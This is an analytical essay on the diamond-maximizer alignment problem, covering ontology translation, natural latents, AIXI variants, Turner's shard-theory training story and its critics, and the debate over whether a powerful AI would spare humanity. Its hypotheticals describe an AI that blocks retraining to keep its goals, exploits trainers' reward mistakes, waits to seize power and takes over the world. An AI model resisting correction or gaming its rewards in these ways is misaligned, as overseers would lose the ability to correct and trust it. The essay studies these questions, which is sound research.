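The agent with the original goal goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as it should. The ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. The middle square has no clear counterpart, so it gets half the utility under the other goal. That would be harmless in a corridor, since the agent could stand on square 4. But suppose a translated goal gave some new material half the value of diamond, and the material took a tenth of the resources to make. A maximizer would then get five times as much utility from the same resources by making the material, and might make no diamond.

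De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and ways of acting. The two corridors differ far less than atoms and quantum fields do, and *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that such cases need different methods. Some changes of ontology only add detail, some reveal that one kind of thing can be made in several ways, and some leave two descriptions with no common measure. Translation also could not have helped AIXI-atomic, because it had no way to adopt a quantum model.

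Translation also requires decisions that the old goal never settled. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition counts it, since it allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether they wanted it to count. Choosing a map that preserves predictions wouldn't settle the question either. The AI could ask its programmers, but Arbital points out that it would first have to find them in its new model. If it had also defined the programmers in terms of carbon atoms, it would have the same problem.

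### Concepts that two agents must share

Translation would be easier if the AI and its designers were bound to have matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can count on this. A latent variable is something that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain how they are related. The theorem concerns three conditions:

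- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: each agent's latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. To someone who knows the latent, observing X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: Alice could work out the value of her latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If agreement and mediation hold, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy "natural".

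In one direction of the proof, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to calculate it from either variable alone, which is redundancy. In the other direction, any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. If Alice's latent can be calculated from either variable alone, it can therefore be calculated from Bob's latent too.

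Temperature is the main example of a natural latent. One can estimate the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant one. De Blanc had worried about an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns that atoms are not fundamental. Natural latents give some reason to expect that the concept of temperature would carry over to the agent's new model of physics.

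Diamond may also qualify. A chip from either end of a stone reveals its crystal structure, and given that structure, the exact arrangement of flaws in one chip should reveal little about the flaws in the other. The fit is only approximate, because impurities from the same growing process could appear in both chips, but the theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines which side that was to within about 0.12 bits.

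These averages depend on the probabilities that Alice and Bob agree on. A maximizer that builds new materials on an unfamiliar planet may create conditions that both agents considered extremely unlikely, where the guarantee is of little use. Wentworth and Lorell also say that natural latents do not always exist, and that agents who share them must still work out which words refer to which latents.

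Even a perfect translation would not have fixed AIXI-atomic. Its giant-computer hypothesis and quantum physics make the same predictions about two chips of a stone. If being diamond is a natural latent over the chips, and the computer's state explains what the chips have in common, then that state determines whether the stone is diamond. In that sense AIXI-atomic has our concept of diamond somewhere in its model, but its utility function doesn't use it.

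### Utility functions about the world

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen 2012) tries to give AIXI a goal about the world itself. It replaces the predicted reward R(q, plan) with U(q, plan), the utility of everything that happens in program q if the agent follows the plan. The agent then gains nothing from a delusion box, because fake pictures don't change how much diamond the program contains. But U has to recognize diamond in every possible program, including the one with the hidden civilization. *Save the princess* makes a related proposal, and a commenter objected that it assumes a utility function that already covers every computable ontology. The commenter accepted that the proposal would work if the environment really were a computable program separate from the AI, but even then somebody would have to write the utility function.

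*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions and proves that an optimal policy exists for each. These functions assign utility to histories of the agent's actions and observations, so a diamond the agent can't detect still doesn't affect the utility. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't imagine it is easy to write down a safe but useful utility function, and that the paper doesn't tackle this directly.

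Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the total. Without this condition, a maximizer may do worse than an agent that wants much less. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t yields a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, so no best policy exists. Mennen shows that an agent that always takes the action with the best prospects would wait forever and get nothing. Similarly, a diamond maximizer could go on enlarging its factory and never make a diamond if enlarging it first were always better. Mennen suggests choosing a tiny ε and committing to a policy whose utility is within ε of the upper limit. The definition of robust maximization allows a similar small shortfall.

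Hibbard's own proposal is closer to what designers might do. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the states of that model. Since the designers can't know in advance what the model will look like, they supply specifications, such as descriptions, images and tables of numbers, for the agent to match against structures in it. Hibbard uses two simple examples to show that such an agent can avoid deluding itself, but he gives no general proof. He accepts that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A match with the wrong structure would be worse for diamond, because the agent would carry on with full confidence.

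### What language models know about diamond

A modern language model contains a much richer specification of diamond than anything Hibbard could have written by hand. It has information about diamond's hardness, optics, price and crystal angles, about the half-life of carbon-14, and about the quarks in a neutron. Each fact constrains what "diamond" could refer to. The LessWrong commenter who thought that language models make most of the diamond problem easy considered another AI with a completely different ontology. The commenter argued that only one mapping between the two ontologies would fit all these facts well, and that it would locate diamond. A more advanced ontology should cause no special trouble, since physicists can find Newton's laws within relativistic quantum theory as a description of how large, slow objects behave.

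This is a good answer to AIXI-atomic as Arbital describes it. The programmers there had one theory of matter and built it into every hypothesis, whereas a language model has learned several theories and how physicists connect them. Wentworth and Lorell add some evidence that different minds tend to converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts the words refer to. Researchers have also found human-recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully merged separate networks.

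Still, the facts may not settle every case. The commenter proposed a detailed specification that excludes carbon near the surface of a crystal or near a flaw, and limits how much carbon-14 a stone may contain. Yudkowsky's definition has no carbon-14 limit, so a crystal of pure carbon-14 would count as diamond under his definition but not under the commenter's. Designers can resolve such cases by picking either answer, since any definition that is close enough will do for diamond, but they would need to find the important cases before a maximizer did.

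A harder problem is that an AI can have a concept of something without pursuing it. A chemist may know everything about diamond and not want to make any. AIXI's best program might contain a complete theory of diamond, but AIXI would use that theory only to predict rewards. One suggestion was to train the part that estimates diamond separately from the agent, but the commenter acknowledged that the agent might still learn to fool it.

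The commenter also described a practical approximation of AIXI that has an explicit place for a utility function and uses a language model as a tool, which would avoid training the goal into a network. If someone could build this, its design would ensure that its knowledge of diamond governed its choices. But the language model's judgments would then be a proxy under heavy optimization, with the same weakness as a reward model far from its training data.

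Developers train goals into present-day systems instead of specifying them directly, so they need to know which of a network's concepts will guide its decisions after training. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, developers can test whether a network has a concept of diamond far more easily than they can predict whether it will try to make any.

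## Whether a learned interest in diamonds survives growing intelligence

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* attempts that kind of prediction. It describes how training might turn a concept of diamond into an interest in diamonds, and how that interest might last while the AI becomes far more intelligent than its designers. Turner made up many of the details and expects many to be wrong. He also doubts that advanced AI will arrive by this route, but he claims that some foreseeable version of the plan should work. Since the only aim is diamonds, the story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone.

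### Turner's training story

In the story's pretraining stage, a very large network learns to predict images, text and other data, and then to imitate people moving around a simulated world. Both sets of data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk toward diamonds because they want them. This should give the network a concept of diamond like ours before it receives any reward, so the reward doesn't have to define one.

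The trainers then let the network control a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. The network already represents the diamond in front of it and already knows how to walk, so Turner expects the easiest change to be something like "if there is a diamond, move toward it". The contrast tests with sapphires and chairs should stop the rule from applying to a broader category. He imagines between 50 and 1,000 such trials. He thinks the trainers don't need an exact definition of a diamond, because the more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby, the more strongly the rule pushes it forward, so the AI learns to seek typical diamonds.

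The next step should keep the AI from settling for a few diamonds. Versions of the interest that make the AI pursue diamonds more aggressively earn more reward, so training strengthens them. The lotteries, which reward the AI for gambling on a larger number of diamonds, also encourage it to seek more of them. Turner notes that the lotteries may also give the AI a weak interest in reward itself.

To make the AI intelligent, the trainers set it harder and harder tasks, such as chess games and real mazes, and put a diamond at the end of each. They never reset its memory, so it can learn to link actions over long periods. Each success also strengthens whatever else helped the AI solve the task, so it may come to like mazes. But a diamond is present every time the AI earns a reward, so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most. The repeated rewards should also protect the AI's concept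 of a diamond. A more knowledgeable AI might find stranger and more efficient categories, but training has little tendency to replace the diamond concept while decisions based on it keep earning the reward.

By this point the AI has other goals too. Power is useful in so many tasks that the AI comes to want it for its own sake. It is clever enough to steal diamonds from its trainers, but it sees that it would do better to wait.

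Then the AI begins to reflect on its goals and how it makes decisions, and it learns to predict how further training would change them. If diamonds are its main concern, it can see that losing interest in them would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids plans that would cause it to lose interest. It might try each update on an isolated copy of itself, reject changes it can't understand, restore an earlier version if its goals have shifted, or briefly set its learning rate to zero so that an update has no effect. Turner expects the AI to be able to read and rewrite its own network, which people can't do with their brains.

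In Turner's scenario, the AI resolves the conflicts among its shards after taking over the world. For example, one shard might make it stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others. Acquiring the 100 first and looking afterwards would have satisfied both interests better. Turner calls the overall agreement among the shards a "values handshake". It replaces shards that influence the AI only in some situations with a single utility function that applies in all of them and that the AI does not want to change. Because the aggressive diamond shards are the strongest, this function favours diamonds, and the AI makes a great many of them.

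Turner lists five open questions:

1. Is the shard picture broadly right?
2. How can designers ensure that the AI forms the concept of diamond?
3. How can they ensure that it forms a diamond shard?
4. How can they ensure that this shard becomes active in enough situations, and connects well enough with the AI's model of itself, that other shards don't remove it?
5. How can they avoid a disastrous change of ontology when the AI starts to understand itself? An AI that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is a program running across a server farm, and it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean.

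He thinks researchers can study the second and third questions in existing systems, because both concern early training. *Let's Agree to Agree* found that networks of different designs learn to classify examples in much the same order, which is one reason to expect results from existing systems to carry over to larger ones. Answering the fourth question probably requires a better theory of how values form.

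### Objections to the early steps

Soares doubts that this training would produce both general intelligence and diamond-seeking. If the tasks are all about diamonds, he expects the training to produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, he expects the rewards to reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

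Turner replied that his tasks already require thought, since trainers can put a diamond at the end of any task that rewards great skill and has a clear finish. He pointed to research on expert judgment to explain how the AI might surpass the people it imitates. Experts are often good at noticing which facts matter but bad at weighing them, and simple formulas that use the same facts can do better. Reinforcement learning might similarly find better ways to combine the skills the AI has copied. Turner admitted that this would take a lot of practice, and one commenter thought the method too inefficient to get far beyond imitation.

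He accepts that the AI would acquire other goals, as it does in his own story, so the dispute is about how strong those goals would be relative to its interest in diamonds. In the harder tasks, clear thinking is also a common element in the rewards, which weakens his argument that diamonds are the common element in all of them. An interest in solving problems would help with both chess and mazes, and training might strengthen it about as often as the interest in diamonds. The trainers could counteract this by including hard puzzles that lead to no diamond and earn no reward, although each reward would then do less to improve the AI's thinking.

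Soares also expects the AI to learn interests that only resemble the intended one, such as an interest in glittering things, stones cut in stylized ways, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why it would learn these instead of an interest in diamonds, rather than in addition to it. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways he expects the story to go wrong. But he thinks fairly simple changes to the training will plausibly fix this.

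John Wentworth, commenting on Turner's story, pointed out that nothing in it clearly rewards the AI for causing more diamond to exist. An AI trained only to approach diamonds might dislike those that are far away, and so resist making diamonds on a large scale. He suggested rewarding the total amount of diamond instead. Turner agreed that trainers could add rewards for making diamonds, but he expected a general appetite for acquiring diamonds to lead the AI to make them anyway. He compared this to his own enthusiasm for Dyson swarms, vast collections of solar panels around a star, which he has never been rewarded for building. His example shows that people can want things they have never been rewarded for, but not that an AI's interest in acquiring diamonds would extend to making them. Wentworth's change still seems worth making.

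His more serious worry was that the trainers would sometimes reward the wrong thing. Suppose they reward the AI 1,000 times, but 10 of those times they were fooled by a fake diamond. An interest in diamonds accounts for 990 of the rewards, while an interest in whatever looks like a diamond to the trainers accounts for all 1,000. If the strength of an interest is proportional to the number of rewards it accounts for, the two end up almost equal. If each extra reward doubles the strength of one relative to the other, the interest in appearances ends up 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as strong.

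Turner expected something closer to the proportional case, in which small mistakes do little harm. Wentworth expected something closer to the exponential one, though he said his argument did not depend on that exact form. Neither cited measurements that would settle the question. Catching more fakes would help against an interest in everything that resembles a diamond, because the trainers could penalize the AI for approaching the fakes they recognized. But it would not help against an interest in stones that pass their inspection, which fits the rewards perfectly however good the inspection is.

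Turner argued that the interest in diamonds has an advantage early in training, when the AI has a concept of diamond but has never observed how its trainers hand out rewards. It should therefore connect the reward with the concept it already has. Wentworth answered that the AI doesn't need to understand the whole process, because any simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes would be enough for it to learn to exploit them. He gave the example of a simulated robot hand that earned approval for seeming to grasp a ball when it was only hovering in front of it.

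Another commenter observed that whether the interest in diamonds survives may depend on what the AI develops first. If it discovers how to exploit its trainers' mistakes before it cares about preserving its goals, each exploit will strengthen the wrong interest. If it already wants to keep valuing diamonds, it may avoid exploiting them. Wentworth accepted that this was possible but thought an AI would learn to notice patterns in the rewards long before it could manage its own training so precisely. Turner and another participant thought that ability could come earlier, and Turner added that an AI that simply kept pursuing diamonds might protect its goal without sophisticated planning.

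### What reflection preserves

Soares's main objection to the later steps is that an AI's goals after reflection depend heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts. His example is a person who could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, this person might decide to care about people who are out of sight, or that people in plain view matter no more than distant ones. Reflection also doesn't always preserve the stronger feeling. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it might, after reflection, keep the unease and lose the enjoyment. Soares sees no argument in Turner's story that reflection would lead the AI to maximize diamond in particular.

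Turner replies that an agent which chooses plans by how many diamonds they produce would reject a change of goals that leads to fewer diamonds. He accepts that a strong desire can lose out, as the enjoyment of mockery might, but says this happens because other strong desires oppose it directly. Interests in diamonds and staples compete for materials and energy, but neither is a desire for the other to fail. The AI could satisfy both, perhaps by making diamonds from one kind of comet and staples from another. Turner still considers Soares's objection a legitimate worry.

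Turner's argument about rejecting harmful changes is good, but it works equally well for other goals. An AI that chooses plans by how much glitter they produce would reject any change that made it care about diamonds instead. This kind of reflection preserves whatever goal the AI is using when it considers changing itself, even a bad one. Turner made his prediction conditional on the AI having a strong diamond shard at the time of the handshake. Soares doubted that the AI would have a diamond shard at all. He expected it to have fragments of the training objective, which it would satisfy best by filling the universe with something other than diamond.

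They therefore disagree mainly about whether the AI has a strong and accurate diamond shard, and whether that shard is active, when its goals become fixed. Early training has to make the shard strong and accurate, but even then it could have little influence if it is inactive at that point, like the interest in pretzels that disappears when the bag is out of sight. For example, an AI might seek diamonds keenly in every maze but give them little thought while rewriting its own code.

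One commenter proposed training reflection like any other situation, by prompting the AI to reflect and rewarding it for conclusions that favour diamonds. This could make the diamond shard active during reflection, but an AI able to reflect on its goals may also understand the training well enough to give the rewarded conclusions for other reasons.

It can also be hard to tell whether reflection has preserved a goal. A commenter asked Turner whether people who reason their way into unusual forms of charity have learned to help others better or have been tricked out of what they used to care about. Turner thought both were possible. Someone who helped only friends and neighbours might decide, on reflection, that distant people matter too, or might give in to argument and social pressure and become a different sort of person. The same question would apply to an AI that extended its interest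 from diamonds to all crystals, though its designers would count that as a failure either way.

Wanting to keep a goal also doesn't guarantee keeping it. Turner says he has avoided some web pages because he expected them to change what he wanted, but has opened others despite expecting the same effect. An AI might be better than people at resisting such temptations, but it would also have to notice subtle changes. For example, an update might leave it pursuing diamonds normally except when it sees a red object, and tests on an isolated copy would miss this if they never included a red object. Turner thinks this example is unrealistic but expects that better ones exist.

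### The bargain among shards

Even if the AI keeps its interest in diamonds until the handshake, the terms of the settlement matter. If D is the amount of diamond it acquires, P its power and G the games it wins, one simple form for the resulting utility function is

U = w_D × D + w_P × P + w_G × G

where the weights w_D, w_P and w_G state how much each thing counts. Turner's argument for the handshake is that the AI can stop wasting opportunities, as it did when it stopped to look at a diamond. But an agent with any set of positive weights would avoid such waste. The argument gives the AI a reason to adopt some utility function of this kind, but leaves open how much weight diamonds get.

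Turner's best guess is that an interest counts roughly in proportion to its strength once it is strong enough for the AI to endorse it on reflection. A commenter on Soares's reply suggested that the shards most closely tied to planning and reflection would end up in control instead. The commenter expected a reflecting AI to treat an urge to eat ice cream on sight as a quirk to plan around, unlike a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable. The AI might likewise plan around an interest in diamonds that began as an urge to approach them. The shards in control might be ones for seeking power or doing science, because the AI uses them when it thinks about itself.

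How often a shard is active during reflection can greatly change its weight. Suppose the shards for diamonds, power and games have strengths of 60, 30 and 10. If only strength counts, diamonds get 60% of the weight. Now suppose each shard counts only when it is active during reflection, which is 10% of the time for diamonds, 80% for power and never for games. Their effective strengths are then 6, 24 and 0, so diamonds get 20% of the weight and power gets 80%. If the diamond shard were never active during reflection, diamonds would get no weight, however strong the shard was in mazes.

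Turner's answer is that he expects training on many kinds of task to make the diamond shard active almost everywhere. He also expects the AI to plan by predicting the results of its plans and judging them partly by diamonds, so the shard should take part in planning. Whether training produces this arrangement is his fourth open question. Another commenter complained that shard theory explains simple reflexes, such as "if there is a diamond, approach it", and interests that can negotiate with one another, but not how the reflexes develop into those interests. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap.

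In a separate discussion, a participant asked Turner whether such an AI would end up maximizing the expected value of a utility function. He thought many would, but said they would choose the function to serve their existing interests. An AI that cared about dogs and diamonds would not adopt a function if it could foresee that doing so would fill half the universe with doglike squiggles and half with diamondlike ones. The participant answered that the AI might choose badly, or that competition from other AIs might force it to choose before it was ready. Turner's safeguard prevents only those absurd results that the AI can foresee and also considers absurd.

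*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a related worry that desires about results in the world may squash desires to act in certain ways, such as honestly, when an AI has both. If so, the interest in producing diamonds might outlast the interest in looking at them, which would support Turner's story, but the desire for power would benefit just as much.

### When the goals become fixed

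Turner relies on the AI learning to value diamonds before it learns much else. One commenter doubted that early learning would matter so much in a very large network. The larger the network, the less training needs to change each of its internal settings. When the changes are small enough, their effects roughly add together, so their order makes little difference. The network may then strengthen every hypothesis that fits its rewards, instead of building on the first one that works. An interest in appearances could become as strong as the interest in diamonds, even if it formed later.

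The commenter said they were very uncertain. Developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might make order matter again. Parts of a network that succeed early might also take over unused parts, leaving less room for competing parts to develop later. Turner replied that this kind of reinforcement learning strengthens what the AI tries, rather than searching intelligently for whatever earns the most reward, and that an AI that pursues diamonds will mostly try things that lead to diamonds. Early preferences lasted in Brown and Young's maze agents, which supports Turner's view, but those networks were tiny compared with the one in his story.

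An AI could also become reflective at the wrong time. Charlie Steiner (2023) warns in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* that an AI that becomes reflective too early will lock in simple goals its designers don't want, while one that becomes reflective too late will already have begun to exploit flaws in its rewards. An AI that faces hard tasks too soon might also learn tricks that have little to do with diamonds. Similarly, a beginner who played chess only against a top program and earned a reward for each piece captured would learn to trade pieces instead of learning how to win.

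Turner answered that there may be no narrow window between too early and too late, because values may form robustly under many kinds of training. Steiner asked how anyone would learn this before relying on it. Turner conceded that high confidence would require more research, but said the plan could work even if nobody knew in advance that it would. Both points seem right, and Steiner's matters more for the assurance that Soares's standard requires.

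Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) treats this timing problem as part of a wider dilemma. It considers a hypothetical AI with two learning processes, one that improves its knowledge of the world and one that adjusts its desires to match its rewards. If the second process runs for long enough, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting, the AI comes to want whatever the reward function favours, including things it rewards by mistake, such as fake diamonds that fool the trainers. If the process stops early, which he calls under-sculpting, the AI keeps the desires it has acquired so far, which may depend on accidents of its training. It must then apply them to situations and ideas it has never met.

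An AI can stop its goals from changing, as in Turner's story, which Byrnes cites as a hopeful example. People similarly avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes agrees that AIs will tend to protect their goals, but considers this a very strong default, not a certainty. A man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because taking it would harm the campaign. Yet people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. An AI that cares about things besides future diamonds might also accept such a change, or even seek it.

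Most people would refuse to become worse people, but a programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, suggests that this difference comes partly from social pressure and partly from people applying their preferences to their own preferences. Turner's AI has only a weak interest in human approval, so if it kept valuing diamonds, the main reason would have to be that it applied its preferences to its own preferences.

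Byrnes thinks the greater danger of stopping early lies in how the AI will extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations. He worries most about concepts such as human flourishing, because people judge whether a strange new case counts as flourishing partly by their own sense of what is good, which an AI may lack. Diamond is less vulnerable because nobody needs moral feelings to recognize it. But an interest in being near diamonds could still fail when the AI learns that it does not itself have a single location. Some researchers hope to find concepts precise enough to avoid this problem. Byrnes knows of none that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful against other dangerous AIs. Even a precise concept of diamond would not be safe, since Turner's AI kills everyone on its way to making diamonds.

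Byrnes thinks it would be too crude to stop all changes to an AI's desires at a fixed time, so he looks at more selective methods. He suggests that the human brain updates its sense of compassion mainly when other people are physically present, but uses it at other times too. This would help explain why people who could secretly benefit by harming absent friends don't gradually learn to do so. A similar rule might let the AI's interest in diamonds change only when a laboratory had verified the stone, and not during other activities such as chess or mazes. This would reduce the effect of mistaken rewards, but the AI would have few chances to learn how its interest should apply to unfamiliar materials. Byrnes offers no solution to the dilemma.

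### The comparison with evolution

Humans are an example of minds that became more powerful after a crude process had shaped their desires. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, and for most of history people spread their genes in large part because they desired sex and felt affection for the children who resulted. Contraception then let people have sex without reproducing. Several commenters on Soares's reply argued about whether this makes the prospects for Turner's AI look better or worse.

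One person asked whether humans would stop having children as they became more intelligent and powerful, merely because they had also acquired other desires such as curiosity. Another answered that there was a substantial chance they would. Today, people with more education and income tend to have fewer children. They spend more on themselves, have sex with contraception or keep pets, and some adopt philosophies that oppose having children. Religions that encouraged large families have lost influence.

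In Derek Thompson's interview *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde says that the world's fertility rate probably fell below the replacement rate for the first time in 2023. The replacement rate, about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries, keeps a population's size constant in the long run. If fertility stayed below it forever, the population would eventually fall to zero.

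The first commenter replied that averages hide the people who still want large families. Many of them have several children despite access to education and contraception, and they seem to value children for their own sake. Evolution produced this desire without foresight or anyone checking for the problems that Soares describes. The commenter concluded that these problems are real but don't guarantee complete failure, and that simple improvements to training might greatly raise the chance of partial success.

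The projection to zero is also questionable. *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (John Q, 2025), a review of a book about depopulation, takes its title from Stein's Law. A simple model shows one way the decline could stop. Suppose a tenth of couples have four children each, the rest have one, and children always have as many children as their parents did. In each generation the first group doubles and the second halves. A population of 100 million falls to 65 million and then to 62.5 million, but recovers to about 91 million in the third generation. Real children often differ from their parents, so the recovery could be much slower or might not happen.

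This kind of recovery is less likely in a single AI. People have different desires, and those who want children have more descendants who share that desire. If an AI loses interest in diamonds, no others that still have that interest can replace it, unless its designers train many AIs and can identify and keep the ones that retain it.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that evolution and AI training work differently. Pope makes this case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), against the related argument that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the training process because human abilities outran evolution. He holds that two processes can look alike but have causes so different that one is no evidence about the other. In his interview with Filan, he says that the genome specifies little about behaviour in a newborn's cortex, and that people form their values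 mainly by learning from experience. On this view, a person's upbringing is the better comparison for AI training. Trainers can also reward individual actions, inspect the network and change course, none of which evolution could do for a child.

Even so, the fertility evidence supports two narrower claims. Falling birth rates show that a desire which reliably led to an outcome in one environment can stop doing so when new technology makes it possible to satisfy the desire without the outcome. This supports Soares's concern about goals such as glitter or nearness. Many people still want children, which shows that a crude process can leave some minds with a lasting interest in something close to what it selected for, and this supports Turner's hope for lots of diamonds. But these people want children to love and raise, not as many copies of their genes as possible. A couple who could raise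 ten children but choose to have two have an attainment ratio of 0.2, and they may be entirely satisfied.

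## How much a small weight on a goal yields

Suppose bargaining among the shards of an AI like Turner's produces a utility function that gives diamonds a weight of 1% and staples 99%. The AI might devote none of its resources to diamonds, or half of them, depending on how much utility it gets from additional amounts of each good, so a 1% weight need not mean a 1% share of resources. If the 1% is for something that only resembles diamond, the AI may make no diamond at all.

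### Dividing one unit of resources

Let the agent divide one unit of resources between staples, s, and diamonds, d, so that s + d = 1. It could have any of these utility functions:

- *Linear*: U = 0.99s + 0.01d. Resources always add 99 times as much utility as staples than as diamonds, however many staples the agent already has. It makes only staples.
- *Logarithmic*: U = 0.99 ln(s) + 0.01 ln(d). Each additional staple is worth less than the one before. The agent does best where moving a little from one good to the other makes no difference, which is where 0.99/s = 0.01/d. Diamonds therefore get 1%.
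- *Capped*: U = 0.99 × min(s, 0.5) + 0.01d. Staples stop mattering once the agent has half a unit of them. Nothing then competes with diamonds, so they get the other half.

Now suppose the small weight is on glitter, and a unit of resources produces 20 times as much glitter when spent on glass as when spent on diamond. The agent gets all its glitter from glass.

| Utility function | Staples | Diamonds | Glass |
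|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Capped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, with glitter | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Capped, with glitter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

There are also cases between the linear and the logarithmic, and beyond. If ρ (rho) measures how quickly additional amounts of both goods lose their value, the agent chooses

d / s = (0.01 / 0.99)^(1/ρ)

The logarithmic agent has ρ = 1. With the same weights, diamonds get about 9% of the resources if ρ = 2 and about 0.01% if ρ = 0.5.

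A weight also means little without units. If a unit of resources made 100 diamonds instead of one, the linear agent would get 0.01 × 100 = 1 from spending it on diamonds and 0.99 from spending it on staples, so it would switch entirely to diamonds. The logarithmic agent would still spend 1% of its resources on diamonds, because ln(100d) is ln(d) plus a constant.

If the amount of diamond is proportional to the resources spent, the linear, logarithmic and capped agents have attainment ratios of 0, 0.01 and 0.5, respectively. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the utility function and what the small weight is applied to, as well as the size of the weight.

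Preserving something can take far less of an agent's resources than giving it a share of them. Suppose leaving one old diamond mine undisturbed would mean giving up a billionth of the agent's resources. Even an agent with linear utility will leave the mine alone if it values the mine's existence at more than a billionth of what it could get from everything it controls. The debate about whether a powerful AI would spare humanity concerns roughly this situation.

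### Whether tiny preferences would decide

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy even though the sun has far more, because it could use both. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to stop people from building another superintelligence that might compete with it. Soares compared people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like them.

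Christiano answered in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources. Most of this gain would come from saving time, since the fastest possible industrial growth would make Earth unlivable. He thought keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, which is almost nothing compared with the time it would have to use the rest of the universe. The energy in the biosphere is negligible even compared with the loss from that delay. A very powerful AI could also make itself safe from human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

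With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine the outcome. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He suspected that most minds have similarly messy preferences, and knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that could justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

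He developed this in the discussion beneath *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's posts from 2023. The more unrelated preferences a mind has, the more chances there are that one of them is a concern for weaker creatures. If a mind has n independent preferences, and each has probability p of being such a concern, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a million preferences and each has a one in a million chance of being for kindness, the chance that at least one is for kindness is about 63%. But this calculation assumes the preferences are independent. If they all came from a single process that either produces kindness or doesn't, the chance could still be one in a million.

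Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and many of them care a little about weaker creatures. As Soares paraphrased the argument, this might justify starting with a probability of about 50% that another mind would also care. Particular facts about human history could reduce that to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. His main worry was a conflict between AIs, in which moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the total, even though it hardly changes the total. A fairly weak AI might also carry out threats during a takeover, or find it hard to neutralize people without killing them. Or an AI's goal might be incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre. He considered all of these more likely than an AI killing people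 out of complete indifference.

### Whether slight care would be the right care

Soares ended his post by saying that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He meant care that would last once the AI had become as capable as possible and had reflected on its goals. He did not defend the claim there, but he presumably thinks that setting the size of the concern is the easy part. To give an AI even a slight, lasting concern for people, designers would have to make it care about the right thing and ensure that the concern survived reflection. Designers who could do both could probably make the concern large.

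This is a good reason to doubt that designers could instil slight care on purpose. But Christiano's argument is mostly about care that arises by accident. He noted that people evolved to be kind without any deliberate effort to make them so, and therefore an inability to solve alignment does not show that an AI would care about nothing.

Soares accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, and that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if it spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he doubted that it would satisfy them in precisely the right way. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow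 up.

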